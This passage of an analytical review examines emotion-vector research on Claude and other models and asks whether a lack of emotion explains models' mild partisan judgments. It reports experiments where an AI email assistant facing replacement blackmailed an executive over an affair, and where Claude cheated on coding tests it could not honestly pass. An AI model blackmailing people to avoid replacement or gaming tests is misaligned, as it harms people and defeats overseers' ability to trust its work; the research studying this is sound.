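These checks show that the vectors track emotional situations. The researchers then tested whether the vectors also affect behavior by using steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model runs.

The researchers first measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities in pairs. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that made the "hostile" vector more active tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered Claude while it processed the descriptions of half of the activities, and did not steer it on the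 other half.

Other scenarios tested misbehavior. In one, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass, so it could either admit this or cheat.

| Steering | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "blissful" | Preference for the steered activities | Up 212 Elo points |
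| Toward "hostile" | Preference for the steered activities | Down 303 Elo points |
| Toward "desperate" | Blackmail | From 22% to 72% |
| Away from "calm" | Blackmail | From 22% to 66% |
| Toward "calm", or away from "desperate" | Blackmail | From 22% to 0% |
| "Desperate", from strongly suppressed to strongly increased | Cheating on the code | From about 5% to about 70% |
| "Calm", from strongly suppressed to strongly increased | Cheating on the code | From about 65% to about 10% |

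These effects are large. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that won half of its comparisons with a rival would win about 15% of them after a drop of 303 points. But the preference experiment used a very strong push, equal to half the typical size of the model's internal activity. The pushes behind the blackmail figures were a tenth as strong.

Steering toward "desperate" and toward "calm" had opposite effects, which general disruption from steering doesn't explain. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative. The particular emotion mattered, as it did when DeSteno and colleagues compared anger with sadness.

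Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, meaning that it behaves in ways modeled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts drive this behavior. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and say that its functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors that represent emotions track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors are used for Claude, the user and characters in a story. The researchers trained a detector to find a speaker's lasting emotional state. It did well on conversations similar to those it was trained on, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little to do with emotion.

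### Anger, hostility and harsh judgments

For partisanship, the results on anger matter more than those on desperation. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked Claude to increase "engagement" among young, low-income players who were spending heavily on a game of chance. The "angry" vector stayed active while Claude reasoned about how the plan would exploit them, then weakened as Claude refused. The vector was also active when Claude refused other harmful requests. This looks something like anger at a wrongdoer on behalf of other people.

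In the blackmail scenario, steering the model slightly toward anger made blackmail more common. Stronger steering made it less common, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage, much as a furious person might. This is the kind of takeover that Scarantino's theory describes, although the researchers had supplied the anger, and strong steering can also simply make planning worse.

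The researchers' test of flattery came closest to studying judgments of other people. Users made implausible claims, and a grader scored how readily Claude agreed and how needlessly harsh it was. Steering toward "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" made Claude harsher, and so did steering away from "happy", "loving" or "calm". In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely, but when steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and said they were having a mental breakdown.

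So emotion vectors can make at least one model judge people more harshly. But these users didn't belong to a rival group, and nobody compared Claude's treatment of them with its treatment of an ally.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, put 25 model-driven characters in a virtual town, divided them into two minimal groups and told some of them that the other group threatened their safety or their traditions. Both kinds of threat increased hostile acts, but threats to safety increased them more. The statements about threats also activated a "hostility" direction inside the model. Intergroup emotions theory predicts this pattern for people.

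Adding the hostility direction raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, but two features of the experiment weaken this result. First, the researchers found the direction by telling the model to respond with hostility in some cases and without it in others, so they may have captured how the model follows an instruction to be hostile. Second, the statements told characters how they felt, as in "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", so a character that then attacks Group B may only be acting out the feeling it was assigned.

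Subtracting the direction, which is more relevant to models' ordinary mildness, lowered hostility only from 1.63 to 1.40. This suggests that a hostile state wasn't adding much to the model's normal responses, although scores so close to the bottom of the scale had little room to fall.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) found a similar gap between what a state can do and what it normally does. Steering a model along a direction associated with pain made it choose options that harmed the user, other models or itself. Its factual knowledge was unaffected, with 138 of 200 questions answered correctly, compared with 137 without steering. The direction was also active when users insulted or dismissed the model, but in those conversations, without steering, the model never picked the purely harmful option in 560 first choices. The result might have been different with a milder harmful option. Still, a state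 that causes harm when amplified can be present at its usual strength without causing any.

Emotional cues in the text also affect models' moral judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that cues of anger and disgust made models rate acts as much less acceptable, while compassion made them more lenient. But the models may have treated the emotion as evidence about the act. The paper suggests that relief, though pleasant, implies that the narrator expected bad consequences and so knew the act was wrong. A reader can infer this without feeling relieved, and can infer from someone's anger that there was something to be angry about.

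### Do other models have such states?

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's internal activity, so independent checks have to use open-weight models.

| Study | Models | Correlation with human ratings of valence |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, a base model | 0.72 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Up to 0.83 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Up to 0.76 |

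The figures in the table show how closely the main way the emotion vectors differ matches people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's procedure with 205,200 new stories. His model had no assistant training, so learning to predict text must be enough to produce this structure. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the structure in two smaller, post-trained models.

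Arousal was harder to reproduce. Hollowell matched Anthropic's correlation almost exactly (0.67 against 0.66) but did not count this as a replication, because the result depended on using the full set of emotions and looking at late layers of the network. Van der Ben and colleagues' result depended on which model had written the stories. This matters for partisanship because arousal helps to distinguish fury from disapproval.

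Both replications show that models organize emotion concepts much as people do, but neither included steering, so they don't show that the concepts affect behavior. Some of the organization is also shallow, similar to how a thesaurus groups "furious" with "enraged". Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the model's starting representation of each token, before the model had taken any context into account.

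Steering experiments on open models provide some of the missing evidence. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behavior at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also had side effects, such as making a multilingual model switch to Chinese. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts came from steering agreed that it shifted the emotional tone as intended. Steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced garbled profanity that didn't express a judgment of anyone.

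Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, instead removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models labeling tweets as positive or negative. A simple classifier using only those directions was right about 89% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, so they contained a lot of relevant information. But removing them lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched strength. With film reviews, the extra loss was even smaller and could have been chance. The result shows that a model can contain plenty of emotional information and make little use of it, though labeling tweets is a different task from judging opponents.

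Researchers' names for directions can also mislead. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), steering along a "pain" direction made a model describe itself as guilty, ashamed or worthless, but none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. An "anger" direction might likewise represent something broader or narrower than anger.

### Representing anger and being angry

Zare argues that representing an emotion concept is not enough for a system to have that emotion. A novelist can imagine a character's rage in detail without being angry. Similarly, a model might represent fear because a character, a user or the persona it is playing is afraid. Human writing describes in detail how fear, anger and shame relate to one another, and a model trained on that writing could learn those relationships without having any emotions of its own.

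As Zare points out, steering doesn't refute this, because a concept can influence what a model writes simply by helping it predict text. Adding "angry" may only make the model write as it would for an angry character. To show that an emotion belongs to the system, researchers would need to find states that follow the system's own history and circumstances, and that human concepts in the training text don't fully explain.

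One of Anthropic's examples comes close to meeting this demand. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The shortage was Claude's own, not a character's, but Claude was also writing about it, so it is unclear whether the vector responded to the shortage itself or only to the description. Zare suggests testing this by giving an agent a resource that really runs out and comparing how it plans with how it plans when a text only mentions such a shortage.

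Zare doesn't dismiss the Anthropic results. On her account, current models have a limited but genuine functional organization of emotion, though they lack stakes in their own continued operation, a history that changes how they respond, and a stable self that the history belongs to. For example, a model can write a grateful letter when someone has been kind earlier in the conversation, but it doesn't go on feeling indebted afterward.

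Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the vectors come from modeling characters but argue that they still matter, because the assistant is one of those characters and the model acts by playing it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

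This reply is strong where the missing-emotion explanation is concerned, because that explanation is about what makes a judgment harsh or mild, and an actor who stays in character can hand down a harsh sentence. If a borrowed representation of anger makes a model punish out-groups, it has the effect that is missing according to the explanation, regardless of whose anger it is. Whose anger it is matters more for whether the model has feelings or deserves moral concern.

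Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these states emotions even in the functional sense. In their view, emotions have two functions in people and other animals: interpreting situations flexibly and reorganizing how the mind works in response. For example, until fear fades, it narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and favors threatening material in memory. Their objection doesn't depend on a model's lack of a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling.

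They think Claude partly does the job of interpretation. They have reservations because Anthropic found one consistent vector for each emotion, while brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear may look quite different in the brain from one person to another, or in the same person a week later. A fixed fear vector therefore looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

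This objection is weaker than it seems. The researchers averaged 1,200 stories to make each vector, and averaging gives a single direction no matter how much the stories vary. The fear vector shows that Claude's responses to frightening stories have something in common. Human fears may also have something in common, even if brain scans haven't found it.

Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganization is more serious. They say that a model runs the same sequence of computations for each token, so an emotion vector changes its output the way any other context would, without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. But this is mostly an inference from how models are built, since the Anthropic experiments measured choices and actions, not attention. Although a model can't produce a given token in fewer steps, it can write more or less reasoning before it acts.

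Anthropic repeated some of the steering on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Peiris (2026) discusses the results in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. Negative emotion vectors made the model stop and think more and take fewer destructive actions, while positive vectors made destructive actions more common. The steering therefore changed how the model decides as well as what it says. This change also resembles the role that affective intelligence theory gives to anxiety.

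Peiris suggests instead that the vectors represent situations, such as having few options left or being observed, and seem emotional only because people describe those situations in emotional language. Steering toward "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as steering toward "paranoid", perhaps because both put the model in a situation that calls for care. She also notes that steering toward "desperate" increased cheating while the model's reasoning stayed composed, although real desperation ought to show in the reasoning.

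People can hide desperation, so the last point isn't decisive. And a state that represents "someone is blocking my way and I'm running out of options" is close to what appraisal theorists say sets off an emotion, so the distinction between a situation and an emotion is less sharp than it sounds. Her proposal does make the distinctive prediction that some misconduct should involve strong activity in the model but none in the emotion vectors. She suggests checking this in cases where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported other internal measurements for those cases, but no emotion vectors.

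If she is right, an "angry" vector may represent that someone has broken a rule. A model could then rate a dishonest senator lower because it had detected the dishonesty, and anger would not be needed to explain the rating.

### What "affect-free" can mean

Someone who calls a language model affect-free might mean that it has no body. A chatbot doesn't have one, so it can't have emotions under James's theory or the usual form of Barrett's. But lacking a body doesn't rule out a state that makes the model harsher.

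People who say a language model lacks emotion might mean that it feels nothing. Neither the Anthropic study nor its critics establish whether that is true. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* compares the word "emotion" with "memory". A person experiences remembering, but nobody supposes that a laptop experiences anything when it retrieves a photograph. The comparison explains how a machine could have a functional emotion without a felt one. The essay goes further and suggests that something like emotions doesn't require feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has feelings. But that lack of evidence doesn't show that Claude has none, so Claude can't yet serve as an example of emotion without feeling.

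They might also mean that nothing inside the model functions like an emotion. The steering experiments contradict this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has states that respond to danger, wrongdoing and failure, and changing them alters its preferences, honesty and harshness toward users. Goldenberg and Gross would not call these states emotions, but the states have these effects whatever they are called. The evidence for other models is more limited, and the strongest results on open models concern the tone of their writing.

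That leaves the weaker claim that a model has emotion-like states but they are only weakly active when it judges an out-group. A finding by Sofroniew and colleagues would fit this claim. The post-trained Claude had less activity than the base model in vectors for intense emotions, such as "spiteful" and "enthusiastic", and more in vectors for subdued ones, such as "brooding" and "gloomy". The shift was about the same for neutral and emotionally charged prompts.

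Researchers could test the weaker claim by measuring the "angry" and "hostile" vectors while a model judges the same senator with and without a party label, then subtracting the vectors to see whether the out-group penalty shrinks. None of the emotion-vector studies did this. Subtraction would show how much of an existing penalty depends on these states, which can't be learned from steering toward anger because steering shows only that a state can make judgments harsher.

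## If models lack emotion, why do some punish unfairness more than people do?

Several language models punish unfairness more than people do in experiments on third-party punishment. In these experiments, one player divides money with another, and an observer who has lost nothing can pay to penalize an unfair divider. Paying brings the observer no material gain, and people often do it out of anger, so a judge who felt no anger should punish less. If a lack of emotion made judges mild in general, the models should be lenient even when the divider carries no group label, as in these experiments.

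### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* compares 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions. In each of 60 rounds, Player 1 split 30 points with Player 2, either equally or unequally, from 16:14 to 20:10 in Player 1's favor. An observer received 10 points and could accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 of them to cut Player 1's earnings to zero. Punishing gave Player 2 nothing extra. Players 1 and 2 changed every round, so punishing couldn't teach anyone to treat the observer better later.

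The main experiment used 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All four are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Each model simulated every participant from a profile of the person's age, gender and scores on traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

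| Judge | Rounds punished | Same model without a profile | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 85% | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% | 44.9 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of punishing, which are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting. People's odds were 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54, and GPT-3.5's were 0.86 ÷ 0.14, or about 6.1, which is 11 times as high. The published ratios are mostly larger because they come from a statistical model that adjusts for unfairness and cost. DeepSeek-V3's published ratio of 8.4 is instead close to what the raw percentages give, while its coefficient in the statistical model implies a ratio of about 90 million. Odds ratios become enormous when a judge nearly always makes the same choice, so the percentages are a better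 guide.

The column without profiles matters most here because it shows the models answering as themselves. The profiles came with an instruction to "completely forget that you are an AI model". Without them, GPT-3.5 was about as harsh and the other three models were slightly harsher, so the models weren't harsh merely because they were imitating particular people. GPT-3.5 was only partly answering as itself, though, because it refused more than 90% of prompts until the researchers told it that it was a fictional human participant.

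The models differed from people most when the unfairness was slight or punishment was expensive. These rates follow from the regression coefficients in the study:

| Judge | Equal split, free to punish | 16:14, free | 16:14, costs 6 points | 20:10, free | 20:10, costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 10% | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 70% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 48% | 100% | 87% |
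| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 86% | 99% | 94% |

When punishment was free, most people also punished a 20:10 split. But people tolerated a 16:14 split more often than not, whereas three of the models almost always punished it, even though they rarely or never punished a 15:15 split. Having to pay to punish deterred people far more than it deterred most of the models. GPT-3.5 even punished the 16:14 split more often when it had to pay.

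Anger isn't needed to explain either difference. The instructions told the models that 15 points each might be fair and that "other allocations are not absolutely fair", which is close to the rule they then applied. The human participants read similar instructions, but a model may take such a sentence more literally. The models also had nothing to lose because their points were worthless, while the human participants' points were worth real money, though only a hundredth of a yuan each.

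A smaller study by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, found more variety. It ran nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most and largely ignored the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, but more often when the split was very unfair. Qwen-2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, rarely punished.

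Qwen also reported the most neutral emotions, as the missing-emotion explanation would predict. But its choices hardly responded to unfairness or cost, so it may not have understood the game. GPT-3.5's results are another reason for caution. It was close to people in this study but far harsher than people in *Outraged AI*, although the two studies share two authors and much of their wording.

### Do the reported emotions measure anything?

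*Outraged AI* argues that emotion drives the models' punishment. The study asked people and models to rate the valence and arousal of the observer's emotion, each from −100 to 100, after the split and again after the choice. People answered by clicking on a grid, and models wrote the numbers.

| Judge | Average valence after an equal split | After an unfair split | Correlation of valence with punishment |
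|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | −4 | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −35 | −44 | −0.10 |
| o3-mini | 31 | −30 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | −22 | −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | −52 | −0.62 |

The correlations cover only unfair splits and adjust for cost. A negative correlation means that judges who reported more unpleasant emotion punished more. This link was much stronger in three of the models than in people. Those models' reported mood also improved more after punishing than people's did, as if punishment had relieved them. GPT-3.5 showed neither pattern. It punished most often of all and had the weakest link between reported emotion and punishment.

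The experiment's design could produce these correlations without any emotional state. The profiles told each agent how emotionally reactive and how sensitive to injustice it was. An agent playing someone indignant would report stronger emotion and punish more, because both fit the character. The prompt also included a sample answer that paired an unpleasant first emotion (−33) with a decision to punish and a pleasant second emotion (24). The researchers later found this same pattern in the results.

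People also reported their first emotion before they learned what punishment would cost, whereas the models saw the cost in the prompt before they wrote anything. A model's first number could therefore reflect a choice it was already likely to make. In one example, Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the same 20:10 split at four prices for punishment and asked for valence on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1. It reported −0.045 when punishment was free, −0.025 at $2, −0.012 at $5 and +0.018 at $10. Four answers are weak evidence, but they fit this explanation, because a feeling about the split itself shouldn't depend on the price of punishing it.

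The researchers' main evidence for cause and effect is a second experiment in which they left out the emotion questions. People and models both punished more when they were asked to report their emotions. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. To check whether giving numbers was enough to increase punishment, the researchers had some people mark the answers to arithmetic problems on the same grid, which didn't make them more punitive. This check was more important for the models, but the researchers didn't run it on them.

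A language model writes each word based on everything before it, including its own answer so far. After it writes that its valence is −50, "punish" follows more naturally than "accept". *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* found that adding emotion to a description of a situation can reverse a model's yes-or-no verdict, and a number the model wrote itself could have the same effect. The emotion report would then cause the punishment without revealing a state that existed before the model wrote it.

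The researchers infer that the models' choices may come from an intermediate emotional state "rather than a fixed rule-based policy". In the same discussion, they also suggest that the models fall back on a learned rule to punish unfairness. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly true.

Models' explanations of their choices don't settle the question either. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge an 18:12 split while playing two characters, one highly altruistic and the other disagreeable and anxious. Both characters reported the same first emotion and chose to punish. The altruistic one attributed her choice to her empathy and altruism, and the disagreeable one to her lack of empathy and strong emotional reactions. In another example, GPT-4o reported a slightly pleasant emotion about the split but still punished, on the grounds that fairness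 is a fundamental value.

Outside these games, models' reports can also fail to match their choices. In a study described in the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, Sarah Hubbard and colleagues gave four models dilemmas in which each option sacrifices something morally important. The models reported that the choices were difficult, yet all four picked the same option in nearly 87% of trials. In earlier research, people facing such dilemmas split roughly evenly between the two options.

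A better test would change the emotion number after the model writes it and before it chooses. If replacing −50 with +20 made the model accept the split, the written number would be what caused it to reject the split before. Researchers could also test whether emotion vectors measured before the model writes anything predict its choice better than the unfairness of the split does.

The missing-emotion explanation would have a problem whichever way such tests came out. If the models' reports of emotion reflect states that drive punishment, then they have functional emotions, and the premise that they lack emotion is false. If the reports are only text, the models punish harshly without emotion, so a lack of emotion doesn't generally make a judge mild.

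### Expecting other people to punish

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found similar harshness in newer models on a different kind of question. The researchers collected 450 everyday violations, such as wearing a brother's underwear, and asked 871 people how observers would feel, what they would do and what they should do. The observers were close friends and family, looser acquaintances, or strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions without personas.

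People expected observers to be fairly tolerant, especially strangers, who they thought would do nothing 60% of the time. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip toward confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. The models also expected stronger condemning emotions. The three open-weight models overpredicted anger by up to 27% and disgust by up to 16%, and the other three overpredicted contempt by up to 18%.

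The models also linked emotion to punishment more strongly than people did. In people's answers, the chance of a sanction rose gradually as the observer's emotion grew stronger, while in several models' answers a sanction was close to certain at moderate levels of emotion. The models also left out much of what might hold observers back. People thought that close friends and relatives would often feel shame or guilt about the violation, but the models mostly did not predict this.

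This study is weaker evidence about the models' own severity, because someone can expect other people to be vindictive without being vindictive themselves. The question about what observers should do is better evidence, since the model has to give its own view of the right response. On plain ratings of how wrong the acts were, GPT-5.2 and Gemini roughly matched people, and Claude was more lenient. So the models were harsher about what should follow from a wrong more than about how bad it was. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains more outrage than everyday restraint, and that post-training may reward decisive answers and open condemnation, but they didn't test either idea.

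### Can the claim be limited to group hostility?

A defender of the missing-emotion explanation can reply that it is only meant to explain why models show less bias against out-groups. A model can punish all cheats harshly without punishing those from a rival party much more harshly. Suppose it takes 40 points off a dishonest senator from its own party and 42 off one from the other party. It judges both severely, but its out-group penalty is only 2 points.

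A model can punish unfairness harshly in these games and still have only a small out-group penalty. General harshness can even hide that penalty. DeepSeek-V3 already punished nearly every unfair split, so labeling the other player a rival could hardly have made it punish more often.

Anyone who defends the emotion explanation must still explain why a lack of emotion would soften models' hostility toward out-groups but not their punishment of cheats. Anger seems to drive both in people, and the evidence is, if anything, stronger for punishment. Both the tranquilizer study of unfair offers and intergroup emotions theory suggest that a lack of emotion should weaken a judge's urge to punish more than its low opinion of an out-group. Models that punish strangers more than people do, but judge out-groups less harshly, don't fit that prediction.

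The best explanation is that severity toward unfairness and severity toward out-groups have different sources. Fairness comes with a rule that an outsider can apply: equal shares are fair, and people who take more deserve a penalty. A speed camera enforces that kind of rule without anger. Partisan hostility has no comparable rule. Few people would defend "judge Republicans more harshly for the same act" as a principle, and those who do judge them more harshly usually identify with the other side. On this view, a model can punish unfairness by applying a rule instead of feeling anger, but it has no substitute for the attachment that makes people hostile to a rival party.

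The first half of this answer is convincing because a rule explains why the models' punishment jumped at 16:14 and why cost mattered so little to most of them. Mackie and Smith's view supports the second half, since they hold that people must feel they belong to a group before they can be angry on its behalf.

But this answer attributes the mildness to a lack of party membership rather than a lack of emotion. If it is right, models would be just as mild with a full set of emotions, much as a hot-tempered foreigner may not care who wins an American election. The defender could reply that belonging is itself an emotional attachment, which is plausible on the expressive view of partisanship. The claim would then be that models have no side they want to win, which is narrower than the claim that they feel nothing.

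Something else can probably also stand in for attachment. A model that can learn from text to punish cheats can also learn from text to distrust Republicans, through the kind of stored associations described in the theory of hot cognition. In Chen's experiment, an arbitrary label was enough to make GPT-5.6 Terra favor its own group. Either the model was attached to a group it had just joined, or group bias doesn't require attachment.

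Researchers could test the limited claim by adding political parties to the punishment game. The unfair player would be a Democrat, a Republican or unlabelled, and the observer would choose the size of the fine, so that an out-group penalty could be detected. Some models would answer as themselves, and others would first take on a party identity. If fines for rivals rose once models had a party, their mildness without one would seem to come from a lack of membership. If the fines did not rise, a lack of emotion could still explain the mildness, but so could training to treat the parties alike.

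## What else could make a model's penalties milder?

The most obvious alternative to the missing-emotion explanation is post-training, in which developers train chatbots to be polite and even-handed. That alone may explain a small out-group penalty, but there are other possibilities. Models sometimes refuse to answer the questions on which they would show bias, and small changes to a task can make their bias several times larger or smaller. Some also discriminate in ways that a search for harsh words would miss.

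### Before and after post-training

Post-training could make a model's penalties milder, whatever emotion-like states the model has. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training usually works. Developers first show the base model many examples of requests and good replies, including refusals of offensive requests. Then the model writes several replies to one request, an evaluator (usually a person) scores them, and training makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If evaluators dislike replies that insult Republicans, the model will insult Republicans less often.

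In their sentence-completion study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu and colleagues compared models at both stages. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. For a human comparison, the researchers took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text. They also analyzed real conversations between people and chatbots.

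| Who wrote the sentences | Odds that "we" sentences are positive, relative to "they" | Odds that "they" sentences are negative, relative to "we" |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the web | 68% higher | 70% higher |
| Models that simply continued the sentence | 93% higher | 115% higher |
| People, talking to chatbots | 86% higher | 158% higher |
| Chatbots, in the same conversations | 80% higher | 57% higher |

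Of the 56 models that simply continued the sentence, most of them base models, 42 showed no statistically detectable difference in hostility from the web text. Predicting text was therefore enough to give those 42 roughly human levels of bias on this test.

In the conversations, the chatbots were much less hostile than the people they were talking to, but showed almost the same favoritism toward "we". Within model families, models trained to follow instructions were also less hostile than their base versions, but no less positive about the in-group. Models trained on evaluators' preferences scored lower on both hostility and in-group positivity.

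This pattern fits post-training somewhat better than a lack of emotion. Evaluators have good reason to mark down an insult to "them" but little reason to mark down pride in "us". A lack of emotion should weaken warmth toward one's own group as well as hostility toward others, and on Mackie and Smith's account it might weaken the warmth more.

The test is crude, though, because "they" in a chat may refer to a user's noisy neighbors or a brand of headphones, and a chatbot's "we" may refer to a customer service department. The researchers also had to prompt most of the post-trained models differently, by showing them a random sentence from the web and asking for a new one. A few models could handle both prompts, and changing only the prompt made some of them less biased and one more biased.

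The study also doesn't show that post-trained models are milder than people in general. Most of the models' odds were less than twice as high for one group as for the other, but that is also true of the human figures of 68% and 70%.

Studies of other models have found similar results. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a Mandarin version on ten Chinese models. According to the 2026 version of the paper, instruction training often narrowed the difference in how positive the sentences were, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested five more recent models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. All five favored "we" and four were hostile to "they", but the favoritism was generally stronger than the hostility.

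Training can also push the bias up. Hu and colleagues trained several small models further to predict the text of tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "they" than for "we" before this training and 550% higher afterward. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" before and 361% higher afterward. The training gave the models more examples of how partisans write, but no body or party to belong to.

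The researchers then repeated the training on the smallest version of GPT-2 with some sentences removed from the tweets. When they removed both the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them", the bias fell to about its original level or lower. The text can therefore account for both the rise and the fall, but a model might still have learned something like partisan anger from the tweets and expressed it.

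Post-training can make models less even-handed. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training and measured how favorably they treated different countries. The spread between countries grew in six families, and in Qwen, a Chinese model, it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. With English prompts, models from all three Western developers became less favorable to China, while those from three of the four Chinese developers became more favorable.

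Research reviewed in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) similarly found that, in hiring, instruction-trained models favored women and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in base models. Post-training seems to teach models particular attitudes toward particular groups, so a model could be mild toward American political parties and still favor some countries over others.

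### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training might remove a model's partisan associations or just stop them from showing. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) investigated this by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that distinguished Republican from Democratic text. Then she gave both versions 84 sentence openings, most of them political, and measured each version's activity along that direction.

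The base model's scores covered a range more than four times as wide as the post-trained model's, and its writing was more partisan. When the prompt was "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model's continuation praised free enterprise and limited government, as if the conservative think tank had written it. The post-trained model's continuation described Heritage as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

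Tam also steered both versions toward a pattern linked to attacks on Joe Biden. The base model then called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting what the model writes.

"Cut" is probably too strong a word, because some connection must have survived. In earlier work, Tam had made the same post-trained model produce partisan text by pushing its activity along the whole Republican–Democratic direction. The direction also came from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship in the same way. Writing a neutral paragraph about a think tank is also a different task from judging a dishonest senator. Still, the experiment shows how a model could learn a great deal about partisan hostility and express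 little of it.

Training to reduce bias may change some models internally more than others. Prama and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the difference in sentiment between "we" and "they" sentences by up to 69%. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compared the internal connections that contribute most to such sentences before and after this training. In the smallest GPT-2, 98% of the 300 most important connections stayed the same, so its behavior could improve without much internal change. In Llama 3, none of the top connections for "we" sentences stayed the same, but 84% of those for "we" and "they" sentences combined did.

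If the bias survives post-training, an indirect cue might reveal it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes a study in which models showed little racial prejudice when the text named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the person wrote in African American English. The effect was strongest in models trained with human feedback. Most experiments on partisanship name the party or the politician, and post-training has taught models to handle such cues carefully. Researchers could describe a senator's church, truck and favorite radio host without naming the party. If the penalty grew, the model's mildness would be due more to the word "Republican" than to a lack of hostility.

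The post-training and missing-emotion explanations can overlap. Anthropic's researchers found that post-training reduced the activity of vectors for intense emotions such as "spiteful" in Claude. Training could therefore make a model milder by weakening a state that works like anger. This would fit the missing-emotion explanation if "emotion" means functional emotion, but its defenders would have to show that the penalty is smaller because of the weaker state rather than a learned habit of writing balanced paragraphs.

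### Partisans with life stories

If post-training makes models mild, base models should be able to show the full human bias. Moon and colleagues tested whether they could. They interviewed base models using an oral history project's questions about childhood, friends, health and politics, and kept the answers as life stories. Then they matched each participant in four earlier experiments with the most similar life story and had a base model continue that story through the same money game the participant had played.

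The experiments used the dictator game or the trust game, the same two games that Iyengar and Westwood used. The table shows how much more people and one base model, Qwen-2.5 72B, gave to their own party's supporters than to the other party's. With the short profiles, the same model received a list of facts such as age, income and party instead of a life story.

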